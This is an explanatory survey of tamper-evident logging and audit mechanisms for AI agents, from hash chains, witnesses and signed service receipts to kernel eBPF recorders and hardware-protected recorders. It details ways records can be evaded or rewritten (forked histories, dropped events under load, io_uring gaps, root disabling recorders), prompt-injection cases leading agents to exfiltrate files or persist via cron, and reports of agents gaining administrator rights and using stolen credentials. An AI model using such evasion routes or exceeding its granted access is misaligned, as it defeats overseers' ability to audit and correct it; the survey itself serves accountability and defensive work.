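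An operator that wants to edit its own log can also take longer than the interval between anchors, because it can delay the next anchor until it has finished. The blockchain's timestamps would reveal the delay, but only if somebody outside was watching for it. When the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps working and the exposed period grows.

Sending each entry to a second machine as soon as it is written would shorten the exposure without extra fees, provided the intruder or operator does not also control that machine. The retailer would need such a copy anyway, because a published root can reveal that an entry is missing but cannot be used to recover it.

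### Blockchain, timestamping service or witness

Readers need a log's earlier checkpoints to catch a rewrite, so transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* advises them to keep their own copies.

Giving copies to different parties is not enough if nobody compares them. Suppose the retailer gives its auditor "8 entries, 820" and gives a customer "8 entries, 70", which comes from a second log that records the $900 refund as $90. Both logs pass every internal check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that readers of a Certificate Transparency log could be misled in this way, and that without a further safeguard those readers have to trust the log's operator.

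One such safeguard is a witness, which stores the last checkpoint it received and requires a consistency proof before it countersigns the next. After countersigning a checkpoint at 820, it will refuse a later one at 70. Seyedkazemi Ardebili traces this safeguard to a witness protocol by Syta and colleagues, and NovaFabric adopts it for its own logs.

A timestamping service offers less. It signs a hash and the time, which proves that the log existed in that form by then, but an ordinary service doesn't check whether each submission is consistent with the last. The retailer could have both 820 and 70 stamped on the same evening and later produce whichever suited it.

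| Anchor | Cost | Who must be trusted | Can the operator keep two histories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain | About $6.89 per anchor on Ethereum, 0.23 cents on layer 2 | The network, to keep running and preserve its history | Not under one account, but possibly under two |
| Timestamping service | Low | The service, for its clock and signing key | Yes, by having both stamped |
| Witnessed transparency log | Low | The witnesses, not to collude with the operator | Not if readers rely on the same honest witnesses |

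The "low" ratings are *Agent Flight Recorder*'s estimates for timestamping services and transparency logs. The researchers did not build or measure either alternative, so the table cannot show how much more a blockchain costs in practice.

Agent Flight Recorder argues that a blockchain is the only option that works when two organisations have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. It considers a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and accepts that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for two companies with an agreed auditor.

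The blockchain's advantage is narrower than this suggests, because the reader still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the operator. If two roots for the same epoch appear under one account, the first counts and the second is evidence of misconduct. But an operator with a second, undisclosed account could publish a different history there and later present that account as the real one. Agent Flight Recorder addresses this by having the operator state publicly in advance which account it uses, for example in a signed document. The parties also have to agree on how to store and disclose the entries. If a retailer and a business customer have to settle these points in a contract, they could also name a witness in it.

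Brömme notes that a blockchain anchor shows only that a record existed no later than the anchor's time. When several agents send anchors at once, their order on the blockchain may depend on fees and network delays. To show that a supervisor approved a refund before the agent issued it, the log needs its own sequence numbers.

### Why a vendor's own witness does not convince a customer

Brian Kuan's *halo-record* is a free software package that companies selling AI agents can use to show customers what an agent did with their data. It records tool calls, data access and approvals in a hash chain that anyone can verify without a secret key. A separate command sends the number of records and the latest hash to a witness.

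The witness can be a file on the vendor's own computer. This lets the vendor detect a disk fault or an intruder who changed the log but not the file, but it gives the customer almost no assurance. Suppose the retailer bought its support agent from such a vendor, and the vendor wants to hide the $900 refund. The vendor changes the amount to $90, recomputes the chain and writes the new latest hash into the witness file. The retailer's check still passes because both files are in the vendor's trust domain.

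The package's documentation acknowledges that customers need a witness they have reason to trust. In Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, Kuan says that vendors who hand over their own logs and ask for trust are breaking the oldest rule in assurance. He plans to fund the project by running a hosted witness, which would put the checkpoints outside the vendor's control. But if vendors pay for the service, the witness will depend financially on the companies it is supposed to check.

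When Kuan presented the project on the forum Hacker News, in a thread titled *Show HN*, one reader asked why someone who holds the whole chain couldn't edit it and then seal it again. Such a person could, so the documentation goes too far in claiming that a self-held chain proves nobody edited the records. The demonstration invites users to delete a line and see that the report detects the deletion, but like Fernandez's trials, it only tests for tampering by someone who doesn't repair the chain afterwards. Another reader thought the main difficulty was that no well-known organisation runs a witness, and Kuan agreed that only someone outside the vendor could fill that gap.

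Kuan's reply and the documentation also overstate what an outside witness can do by presenting it as the way to prove that nothing is missing. A witness can detect when a vendor deletes a record after sending a checkpoint that covers it. But Zhao proved that even an independent checkpoint does not reveal an action that was never logged.

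## Receipts signed by the service an agent calls: Notarized Agents

Agent Flight Recorder makes later edits visible, but the operator's software still writes every entry. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should sign the record instead. For example, a payment provider sees the request for a $900 refund and knows whether it paid. The agent's platform does not hold the provider's signing key.

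Suppose the retailer rents its support agent from a vendor, which runs the harness and the hosts. In Figuera's terms, the retailer is the agent's owner. The protocol, Sello, is meant to give the retailer a reliable record even if the vendor is dishonest or an intruder controls the vendor's machines.

### A $900 refund with a signed receipt

The retailer has a key pair for encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The agent presents each service it calls with an authorization token, which is a signed statement of what the agent may do. In Sello, the token also contains the retailer's public key and can list the logs that should receive the receipts. The refund takes seven steps.

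1. The provider receives the request and checks the token issuer's signature.
2. It pays the refund, or refuses if its own rules forbid it.
3. It writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, the time, the result ("success", "error" or "denied") and hashes of the request and the reply.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the retailer's public key.
5. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key.
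6. It submits the signed receipt to a public transparency log.
7. The log returns an inclusion proof for the receipt.

The provider also signs a receipt when it refuses a request. If the provider blocked a $900 refund and the agent then made two refunds of $450, the retailer would have three receipts. If the retailer's own approval service blocked the $900 request, the request would never reach the provider, and the retailer would have only two receipts.

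Putting the key inside the token stops a hijacked agent from substituting its own key and leaving the retailer unable to read the receipt, because changing the key would invalidate the issuer's signature. But this protection depends on who issues the tokens. Figuera assumes that the attacker lacks the services' signing keys and the owner's private key, but does not say the same of the token issuer's key. A vendor that also issued the tokens could make one containing its own encryption key and use that token for the refunds it wanted to hide.

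The receipt contains only a hash of the request. If the vendor's log lists a $90 refund when the true amount was $900, the retailer can hash the logged request and see that it does not match the receipt, but the hash does not reveal the true amount. To check the rule that refunds above $500 need approval, the retailer needs either the original request or a receipt in which the provider put the amount in an optional field.

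### How the retailer finds and checks the receipts

Each receipt has a small unencrypted header that identifies the log, the key that signed the receipt, and the token (by its hash). The retailer reconstructs what the agent did in eight steps.

1. It hashes its copy of the token.
2. It asks every log it trusts for receipts with that hash in the header.
3. It checks that each receipt names the log that returned it.
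4. It checks the inclusion proof against a Merkle root that witnesses have countersigned.
5. It looks up the service's public key in a registry.
6. It checks the service's signature.
7. It decrypts the receipt with its private key.
8. It reads the contents.

A receipt that fails any of steps 3 to 7 is invalid.

Receipts require little computation. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. At the slightly slower rate Figuera measured for batches, checking 100,000 receipts would take about 32 seconds. Each receipt takes up 467 bytes. The tests used a simulated log inside the same program, so the timings leave out the time a real service would spend sending receipts over a network. Figuera suggests that services answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background.

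The retailer can still miss receipts. If the log holds 20 for the token and its operator returns ten, all ten pass every check. Figuera distinguishes this problem from tampering and offers three remedies: the log could sign a statement that its response is complete, the retailer could download the whole log and search it, or services could submit each receipt to several logs. Sello's first version does not guarantee completeness.

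Receipts may be hard to find even in a log that is run honestly. Sello's reference log is Rekor, which the open-source project Sigstore runs for software signatures, and Figuera acknowledges that finding receipts by token in Rekor may require extra infrastructure. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announces a new version that drops both the search index and support for the signature format Sello uses. Sigstore later decided to keep version 1 as the default public log for the foreseeable future, so Sello does not have to adapt immediately.

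### What a compromised platform cannot change

An intruder who controls the vendor's platform can rewrite every log stored there, but not a receipt that is already public, because changing the receipt would invalidate the provider's signature and deleting it would change the Merkle root that the witnesses countersigned. The intruder can submit a counterfeit receipt, but it will fail the signature check unless they have also stolen a service's key.

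| Situation | What the receipts establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misbehaves | The provider received and paid the request for a refund to a stranger | Actions that reach no signing service |
| The harness writes falsely or omits calls | The request does not match the $90 entry, and a duplicate refund has its own receipt | The true amount, if the receipt has only hashes |
| An intruder or agent controls the platform | Logged receipts are intact, and new calls still produce receipts | Calls made with tokens the retailer does not know about |
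| The operator edits the record | The vendor cannot alter the receipts to match its edited log | Disclosure, if the retailer runs the agent itself |

The last row matters to outside auditors. A retailer that runs its own agent is both owner and operator. It cannot rewrite the receipts, but nobody else can read them without its help, and it might disclose only some of its tokens. Figuera suggests, but has not built, an extension that would also encrypt each receipt to a regulator's public key, so the regulator could read it without the owner's cooperation.

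### Actions that leave no receipt

An agent that deletes files on the vendor's host calls no outside service, so nobody signs a receipt. Figuera calls the general problem "suppression" and considers it the protocol's most fundamental limitation, because an empty log could mean either that the agent did nothing or that it acted elsewhere. Receipts from internal services would not help much if the intruding agent could reach their signing keys. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory and might have been able to use any signing key kept there.

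As a partial remedy, Figuera proposes that some services send signed signals at regular intervals, so that a gap would be evidence of suppression. The vendor could block the signals, though, and even an unbroken series would not show whether a file had been deleted on the host.

The same gap appears when a service does not take part. In the May 2026 draft, Figuera says that no services have adopted the scheme and that they have no reason to issue receipts. The technical barrier is low. By mid-June the project had released Sello, a Python package that adds receipts to a service's existing functions and submits them in the background. A crash before submission could lose a receipt, and the retailer could not tell this apart from a call that never happened.

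Figuera sees three possible incentives for services to issue receipts: a legal requirement, a payment system that settles only with services that issue them, and customers willing to pay more for services they can check. The second has a partial precedent in x402, a protocol for paying for online services. *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an optional x402 extension in which the server signs its price before payment and a receipt afterwards. The receipt records the service's web address, the payer's wallet, the payment network and the time. x402 promotes these receipts as proof of purchase for reviews and as evidence in disputes, which gives sellers a commercial reason to issue them.

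However, the server returns the x402 receipt to the paying client. If the client is the vendor's harness, a dishonest vendor can throw the receipt away, even though it cannot forge it. In Sello, the provider sends the receipt to a log without passing it through the vendor.

Service-side signing alone is also less unusual than Figuera's comparison suggests. The paper scores seven other receipt systems and credits none with service-side signing, but it describes how one of them, Signet, lets a server sign its responses with its own key. Sello has a stronger claim to novelty in its combination of service signatures, encryption to the owner and a public log.

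Work on a common standard is at an early stage. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kuehlewind (2026) asked the IETF for an exploratory session on auditing agents, but the IETF declined on 6 July. Kuehlewind and Birkholz updated their draft in September, but no IETF working group has adopted it.

### A service that lies

A provider can also sign a false receipt. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats a signature as a participant's commitment to the record's accuracy, not as proof that the action happened. That commitment still helps in a dispute because the provider cannot later deny having made it.

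Figuera compares the services to notaries, but a payment provider, unlike a notary, has a stake in the transaction. If it paid the customer twice through its own fault, it might prefer to sign only one receipt. It could also invent receipts for any token an agent has ever shown it, because the agent does not countersign them.

Figuera addresses this by comparing receipts from several services. A refund also reaches the customer's bank, so a provider that reported a false refund would need the bank to confirm it. This works only if the bank also issues receipts and does not collude with the provider. Sello also merges receipts that match in service, token, action, hashes and time to the second, which catches a service that carelessly issues the same receipt twice. A dishonest service could avoid this by writing a different time.

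Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, test a narrower kind of receipt, in which the receiving organisation signs that it admitted a particular message under a particular policy. They require this signature because a message's presence in a log does not show that the receiver got it. Their verification program gave the expected answer in all 2,000 test calls, including 700 in which it rejected a receipt that had a valid signature but belonged to the wrong message, receiver, policy or outcome. The calls reused ten synthetic cases, so they show that the checks work as designed but do not measure how often they would fail in practice. The guarantees do not cover collusion or stolen keys.

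### Stolen tokens and stolen keys

A thief who copies the retailer's token can request refunds with it, and the provider will sign receipts for them. The thief cannot redirect those receipts, so the retailer will still see them. But the receipts identify only the token, not who used it, just as the gateway in Zhao's email example recorded only a shared account.

An agent can also use somebody else's token. OpenAI's agents used stolen Hugging Face credentials in July. If Hugging Face had issued Sello receipts for those calls, the receipts would have gone to the credentials' rightful owners. The owners might have raised the alarm, but OpenAI would not have found the receipts by searching for its own tokens.

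If someone steals the provider's signing key, they can forge valid-looking receipts until the provider revokes the key. Suppose a thief takes the key on 10 March and the provider revokes it on 12 March. On 13 March the thief signs a receipt dated 4 March. Sello ignores the date inside the receipt and uses the time the log added it, so the retailer rejects the forgery. A forged receipt that reached the log on 11 March would still pass. The retailer may rely on a copy of the key registry that is up to 24 hours old, so it could accept forgeries for up to a day after the revocation.

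Using the log's clock for revocation, which Figuera presents as new, is a small step from existing practice. Sigstore already uses the time of inclusion in Rekor to check whether a signing certificate was valid. Rekor's second version no longer returns signed times, so Sello would need a separate timestamping service with that version.

The registry, which Figuera calls a stopgap, is another weak point. It is a signed file that links keys to services, and whoever controls its signature could add a false key under the provider's name.

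### What an observer can learn

Anyone can read the log, but without the retailer's private key they see only the headers and the times. These show which service signed each receipt and which receipts belong to the same token. A competitor who connected a token's hash to the retailer could count the calls the retailer's agent makes to the payment provider and see when they peak.

Encryption also leaves the length visible. In Figuera's measurements, a 234-byte receipt body becomes 282 bytes when encrypted. The encryption method accounts for all 48 added bytes, so there is no padding. Because "denied" is one letter shorter than "success", an observer could distinguish a refusal from a payment if the two receipts were otherwise the same length. Padding every receipt to a fixed size would solve this.

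Anyone who has the token can compute its hash and look up all its receipts. Figuera requires tokens to contain at least 128 bits of randomness, which stops outsiders from guessing them. But every service the agent calls sees the token. If the agent uses one token everywhere, the payment provider can find out how often the agent calls a rival. Figuera suggests private information retrieval, a technique for searching a database without revealing the query. That would hide the retailer's searches from the log's operator, but would not stop a service that already has the token from looking up the receipts. A separate token for each service would be more effective.

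The encryption must also hold for as long as the log exists. The retailer can no longer read its old receipts if it loses its private key, and anyone else who obtains the key can read them all.

### Evidence before the act

The retailer gets its receipt after the money has left. For actions that nobody can undo, *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes collecting signed evidence before the agent acts, which it calls institutional attestation. The approach follows how institutions control doctors, who may reason as they like but can prescribe a controlled drug only with a verified patient record, a drug-interaction check and a valid licence.

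For an AI agent that prescribes, the process has five steps.

1. The agent tells a central component, the hub, that it wants to prescribe a drug. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the evidence required.
2. The agent contacts the patient-record system, the drug-interaction service and the licensing authority. Each checks one condition and signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
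3. The agent delivers the answers to the hub, which checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times and confirms that nothing is missing.
4. The hub applies fixed rules to the answers, such as a minimum patient age of 18, and refuses unless they allow the action. If they do, it either issues the prescription or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so.
5. The hub records the decision and the signed evidence in a tamper-evident log.

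The agent carries the evidence but cannot forge it, because it has none of the signing keys. The identifier stops it from reusing a drug check from another patient's request. Alshammari and Bahsi's tests show why this link has to be exact. Their earlier program checked that an insurance claim came with a valid medical result for the right case and examination, but not that the claim referred to that result. In one test, it accepted all 200 mismatched results, and it rejected them all after they added a signed reference to the exact result.

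When attestation is required before an act, the hub refuses to act if any signature is missing. A missing receipt, by contrast, is ambiguous, and the damage may already be done. Attestation also covers facts that a receipt leaves out. A pharmacy's receipt can show that it received a prescription, but not that anyone checked for interactions with the patient's other drugs. Before paying the $900 refund, the retailer could require the courier's signed statement that the broken espresso machine had come back and a supervisor's signed approval.

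The attestations do not show whether the action then succeeded, so receipts are still needed. Attestations and receipts can also form a chain. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, a prescription for a patient transferred from elsewhere requires the hub's signed receipt for the earlier release of the patient's medical records.

An authority can still sign a false statement, and a licence can lapse between the check and the prescription, though a short expiry time narrows that gap. The hub cannot tell whether the agent's request serves the user's real goal, or whether the agent has split a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the rules, such as two refunds of $450. Collecting several signatures takes time, so Salfeld-Nebgen recommends the method for high-stakes actions, not routine ones. The paper describes a working prototype but gives no measurements of the delay.

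Whoever runs the hub has a great deal of power, because the hub holds the list of trusted keys and has the authority to act. If the operator runs the hub, it could register its own key under the name of the drug-interaction service, though a reviewer who knew the service's real key would notice. The operator could also issue a prescription without logging it, and only an outside record, such as a receipt signed by the pharmacy, would reveal that.

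## Recording from the operating system: AgentSight

When an agent deletes a file on its own machine, no outside service issues a receipt. But a program has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open or delete a file, start another program or connect to a network. A recorder in the kernel can therefore log what happened on the machine even if the harness logged something else or nothing.

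### What a single tool call can hide

Suppose the retailer also has an agent that maintains its servers, and the model calls a tool in the harness to run a script named tidy.sh. The harness logs one tool call, with the command and whatever the script printed. But the script might start a Python program that opens the customer database, and that program might start another that sends a file to a stranger. These steps don't pass through the harness, so even a harness that accurately logs everything it handles has no entries for them. It also has no entries for what a binary (a ready-compiled program) does after the agent downloads and runs it, or for what a child process does if it keeps running after the tool call ends.

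Application tracing tools leave the same gap, because they cover only software whose developers added tracing code. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an agent's script write a temporary file and rename it. A separate monitoring script on the same machine later read the file. The tracing tool Langfuse recorded the agent's steps but nothing the monitoring script did.

The security company Sysdig reports that the kernel registers about seven processes for every action in an agent's log, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026). This is an early figure from a company that sells a kernel-level recorder, and the ratio will vary with the agent's task.

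### From a model's reply to a changed file

AgentSight, released in August 2025, uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel. Before accepting a program, the kernel checks that it will finish and will not write to forbidden memory. The program then runs whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the start of a process. Using AgentSight requires no changes to the agent's code.

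As Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe it, the system works in six steps.

1. An administrator starts AgentSight, which loads its eBPF programs.
2. One program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic in libraries such as OpenSSL. It copies the harness's messages to the model before encryption and the model's replies after decryption.
3. Another program records which processes start, which files they open and which network addresses they connect to.
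4. A filter in the kernel follows the agent's process and all its descendants, and discards events from other programs.
5. A matching program outside the kernel links each reply to the events that appear to follow from it.
6. A second language model reads the linked record and judges whether it shows an attack or a fault.

The matching program combines three signals: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and whether it contains text from the reply, such as a file name. Suppose the model sends the maintenance agent's harness the command "python3 set_limit.py limits.conf", which should change the refund limit.

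| Time after the reply | Event | Descends from the agent | Text appears in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | Harness starts a shell | Yes | Yes, the command |
| 45 ms | Shell starts Python | Yes | Yes, the script's name |
| 120 ms | Python opens limits.conf for writing | Yes | Yes, the file's name |
| 135 ms | Python opens approvals.log for writing | Yes | No |
| 140 ms | Backup program opens limits.conf for reading | No | Yes, the file's name |

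All three signals link the reply to the opening of limits.conf. The reply never mentioned approvals.log, but descent and timing still link the reply to the opening of that file. An auditor would want to know why a script that sets a limit opened the approval record, but the harness's log would contain only the command. The filter discards the backup program's event, although its timing and file name both fit.

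Opening a file for writing does not change it. Agent-Warden, a later system, logs a write only after the kernel reports that the write transferred some bytes. Even then, an auditor needs copies of the file from before and after the write to see what changed.

Timing is the weakest signal. If the script waited ten seconds before opening limits.conf, the event would fall outside the window. The script's descent from the agent would still connect the event to the agent, but not to a particular reply if the model had sent several in the meantime.

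### Three demonstrations and the cost of recording

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on three cases. In the first, they asked a coding agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent send /etc/passwd, the file that lists a Linux machine's user accounts, to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which ran from the page visit to the file transfer. The second language model gave the trace a high attack score because the actions did not fit the stated task.

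The other two cases concerned faults. A research agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In a team of six coding agents, AgentSight recorded 3,153 merged events and showed agents waiting and retrying because they needed the same locked files.

Each case is a single demonstration. Zheng and colleagues write that their signals establish causes definitively, but they did not measure how often these causal links were wrong or how often the second model would flag a harmless run. The trace given to that model also includes the attacker's hidden prompt, which might mislead it too.

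Recording slowed the agent by 3.4% when it studied a codebase, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a program. The paper's summary gives the overhead as under 3%, which is true of the average (2.9%) but not of the first two tasks. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement on another machine with similar tasks and got 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which also average 2.9%. The average therefore looks sound, but the figures for individual tasks, which come from three to five runs each, are less certain.

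### Linking events when the match is uncertain

Bao and colleagues describe an attack that AgentSight's matching cannot trace to the agent. A hijacked agent writes a script and schedules it with cron, the Linux service that runs jobs at set times. An hour later, cron runs the script, which gives the attacker remote control of the machine. The matching fails because the new process descends from cron rather than the agent, and the delay far exceeds the 500-millisecond limit.

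AgentLoupe solves this by labeling the processes and files the agent affects. When the harness sends the model a new prompt, an eBPF program gives the exchange a number. Child processes inherit the number, and so do any files they write. A process that later opens or runs one of those files also inherits the number, even if it has no other connection to the agent. In a test of the cron attack, AgentLoupe traced the remote connection back to the exchange that had produced the script.

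In another test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe gave the later session's prompt a new number and recorded a reference to the old one. This keeps the two chains of events separate but linked.

A label proves that a program had contact with something labelled, but not that the contact influenced what the program did next. If a harmless program opens a labelled file and then does something unrelated, its later actions may carry the label too. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. They also argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks, but leave a direct comparison to future work.

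Agent-Warden uses a simpler mark, which shows only that something is connected to the agent. It follows four rules:

- A new process inherits its parent's mark.
- A file takes the mark of a process that successfully writes to it.
- A process takes the mark of a file that it successfully reads.
- When a marked process ends, its parent takes the mark.

The last rule deliberately marks more processes than necessary. A parent process is marked even if it never used its child's output, and if the original parent has already ended, the mark may go to an unrelated system process. In the test with the renamed file, Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two versions and two kinds of processor. This shows that the software applies its rules reliably in one scripted scenario, but it doesn't provide an error rate for real work. The marks on files are held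 in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts and sometimes when it runs short of memory.

ExecWeave takes the opposite approach and leaves out doubtful links. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, argue that blaming the wrong agent can do more damage than admitting that the cause is unknown. For each command *c*, the software collects the set *K(c)* of observed processes that fit the command and started within a limited time, by default at most three seconds. It then applies this rule:

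link(*c*) = *p* if *K(c)* = {*p*}, and no link otherwise

If two of the retailer's agents run "python3 test.py" within a second of each other, two processes fit each command, so ExecWeave draws no link. This resembles the "undecidable" verdict for the email claim. When ExecWeave does draw a link, it labels it as inferred, not as proof of cause.

But the rule can fail if the recorder misses a process. If it records only one of the two Python processes, that process becomes the only candidate for both commands, and one link will be wrong. Wong and Chen call this "false uniqueness" and reproduced it in a test where they removed the correct process and left one incorrect candidate.

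ExecWeave's portable recorder is prone to such gaps because it checks for running processes at intervals instead of using eBPF. For processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds, it detected 18 of 30 when it checked every 20 milliseconds and none of 30 when it checked every 500. A second, Linux-only recorder follows system calls instead of checking at intervals, but Wong and Chen did not compare the two.

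| System | What it links | What it does when unsure | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Model replies to events | Combines three signals, then asks a second model | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| AgentLoupe | Model exchanges to processes, files and connections | Refers to the earlier exchange without merging the two | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | Agents to processes and files | Marks too much | 0.2% to 3.5% |
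| ExecWeave | Commands to processes | Draws no link | 62% to 409% |

The slowdowns come from different tasks and machines, so small differences mean little. ExecWeave's slowdown is much larger partly because its test programs did little except handle files and start processes. The 409% slowdown comes from a job that took less than a tenth of a second without recording.

### Whether the kernel boundary is tamper-proof

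Zheng and colleagues describe the boundaries that AgentSight monitors as tamper-proof, and Sysdig makes a similar claim about its own kernel record. These claims are largely right for ordinary processes. An agent without administrator rights cannot remove an eBPF program that an administrator loaded, stop the recorder or delete events from the kernel's memory. A harness that logs a $900 refund as $90 cannot change this record either.

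AgentSight's saved records may be less secure than its recording process. According to the project's documentation (eunomia-bpf, *AgentSight*), the "record" command saves each session by default to a database file in the current directory, while the agent runs as the normal user. On Linux, a user who can write to a directory can usually delete any file in it, even one that belongs to the administrator. An agent working in that directory might therefore be able to delete the record of its own session. Saving the database in a directory the agent can't write to would prevent this.

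An agent can also act in ways that the recorder doesn't cover. On Linux, a program can use the io_uring interface to queue file operations without making the usual system calls. *Hardening eBPF for runtime security*, Fournier's account of five years of eBPF work at the monitoring company Datadog, warns that tools that monitor only the usual calls have significant gaps as a result. Agent-Warden does not cover io_uring, or changes that a program makes to a file by mapping it into memory. Some harnesses have their encryption code built in, so AgentSight has to find that code inside each program to capture traffic with the model. It cannot capture the code editor Cursor's traffic through eBPF.

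The claim fails once someone controls root, the Linux administrator account. They can then stop the recorder, remove its eBPF programs and rewrite its database. They can also use eBPF to hide processes, as Fournier's team showed in 2021 with a demonstration rootkit, a tool for hiding an intrusion. Cui and colleagues therefore assume that the kernel and the component that loads their software stay trustworthy. This assumption could realistically fail, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights on several systems in July 2026.

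Even the records of events that led to the takeover are at risk, because a recorder holds them briefly in memory before saving them. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents a recorder called Nitro that addresses this problem. Like Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, Nitro erases each key after use, but it works inside the kernel as each event occurs, so the keys that protected the records of the break-in are erased before the intruder becomes root.

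But Nitro cannot stop the intruder from wiping the entries. In the researchers' configuration, events can wait in memory for roughly a second before they reach the disk. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues assume that the machine regularly sends its logs to a trusted machine elsewhere. The longer the interval between transfers, the more an intruder can destroy. If the retailer's server sends events continuously, the record of the break-in will probably survive.

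The operator has root from the start, so a kernel record is independent of the agent and the harness, but not of the retailer that owns the server, unless the recorder runs in protected hardware. Linuxiac's *Cisco and OpenAI Unveil Shirudo, an eBPF-Based Linux Security Platform* describes a system that uses a security chip to keep a verifiable record of which protections someone has activated or removed. A similar record for AgentSight could show that an administrator had switched it off, but not what happened while it was off.

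### Events lost under load

A kernel recorder places events in a fixed-size buffer, and another program empties it. If events arrive faster than that program can handle them, the recorder drops some. Gregg (2023), a developer of eBPF performance tools, points out that an attacker can exploit this by flooding the machine with harmless events until the recorder misses a harmful one. Gregg recalls older systems that halted the machine if the kernel could not log an event. This kept their logs complete but allowed anyone who could overload the logging to shut the machine down.

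In seven stress tests, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues measured how much log data four recorders lost:

| Recorder | Fingerprints to detect tampering | Log data lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit | No | 0% to 4.9% |
| eAudit with fingerprints added | Yes | 10% to 52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2.2% |

Adding fingerprints to eAudit without redesigning it caused heavy losses, so better protection against tampering can make a log less complete. Even a 2.2% loss would remove about 22,000 of a million equal-sized entries, which is a lot for an auditor who needs every event. These tests were deliberately extreme, and an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model will rarely produce such a load by itself.

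Zheng and colleagues say that AgentSight's filter handles the volume of events without loss, but they report no measurement of lost events. The filter removes events from other programs, but not a flood of events from the agent itself, because it lets events from the agent's own processes through.

Losses can also make the remaining events misleading. Fournier explains that events may arrive late or out of order under load. If the record of a process opening a file arrives before the record of which program that process is running, the recorder may attribute the file access to the wrong program. A recorder should therefore report its gaps. AgentLoupe does this for model traffic by flagging partially captured messages, and a count of dropped events would do the same for system calls.

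### Remote services and captured secrets

A recorder on the retailer's server can show that the harness connected to the payment provider at 10:14:31. It may also hold the text of the request, if the harness used an encryption library that the recorder monitors. But it cannot show whether the provider moved the money, as the provider's receipt would. Wong and Chen note the same limit for tools and models that run on other companies' machines. If an agent sends commands to a rented sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did in July, a recorder on the original host shows the connection but not the processes that start in the sandbox.

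On the host, AgentSight may collect more than its owner wants. Because it copies traffic before encryption, its database can contain prompts, replies, file paths and request headers, and headers often carry the keys to paid services. The project's documentation tells users to treat its logs and databases as sensitive. For the retailer, they could include customers' complaints and addresses and the maintenance agent's passwords. An intruder who found the database could get all of this without breaking into the other systems one by one.

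Sending events off the machine quickly protects them from an intruder, but it also copies these secrets to a second machine. One compromise is to send only process names, file names, times and hashes immediately and keep the full text encrypted on the host. ExecWeave's connections to agent frameworks also store only this kind of descriptive data by default. With this approach, if an intruder wiped the host, the retailer could still show that a Python process had opened approvals.log, but would have lost the prompt that might explain why.

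## Recorders in protected hardware: the HANSARD architecture

A recorder in the kernel is safe only until someone takes over the machine's administrator account. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and keys out of even that administrator's reach. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the signing keys for agents' logs there. Their August paper covers systems in which several agents, possibly from different companies, pass work to each other. It assumes that the parties an investigator would suspect also produce the record, so agents may anticipate an investigation and part of the logging system may collude with them.

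HANSARD is only a design. Sardianos and colleagues call it "an architecture, not a system" and report no prototype, tests or cost figures. Protected hardware itself is sold commercially, and other researchers have built and measured related tools.

### Five recording points

HANSARD calls its recorders "witnesses", but they differ from the outside witnesses that countersign a log's checkpoints. It places recorders at five points. The table shows what each would record if the retailer's support agent handed the $900 refund to another company's refund agent.

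| Recording point | Example |
|---|---|
| Model call | The support agent's harness sends the customer's complaint to the model |
| Memory write | The support agent notes in shared memory that order 2217 arrived broken |
| Delegation | The support agent hands the refund to the refund agent |
| Message between agents | The support agent tells the refund agent the amount |
| Tool call | The refund agent asks the payment provider to pay $900 |

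Each recorder numbers the entries on each channel, links them in a hash chain and continuously publishes fingerprints of the log outside the host. The recorders also label text by its source. If an agent writes something based on untrusted text into shared memory without a recorded check, the system raises an alarm. An agent's explanation of its own reasoning is also recorded, but investigators may not use it as evidence of what caused an action.

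### What a verifier learns from attestation

On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine) can read and change all of their memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how one widely used product prevents this. A separate security processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each protected virtual machine, and the hypervisor never receives it. The hardware also tracks the owner of each page of memory, which stops the hypervisor from secretly swapping or altering pages.

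Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which software started in the protected area. An auditor could check the retailer's recorder in six steps.

1. The auditor sends the recorder a random number.
2. The recorder hashes this number together with its own public signing key.
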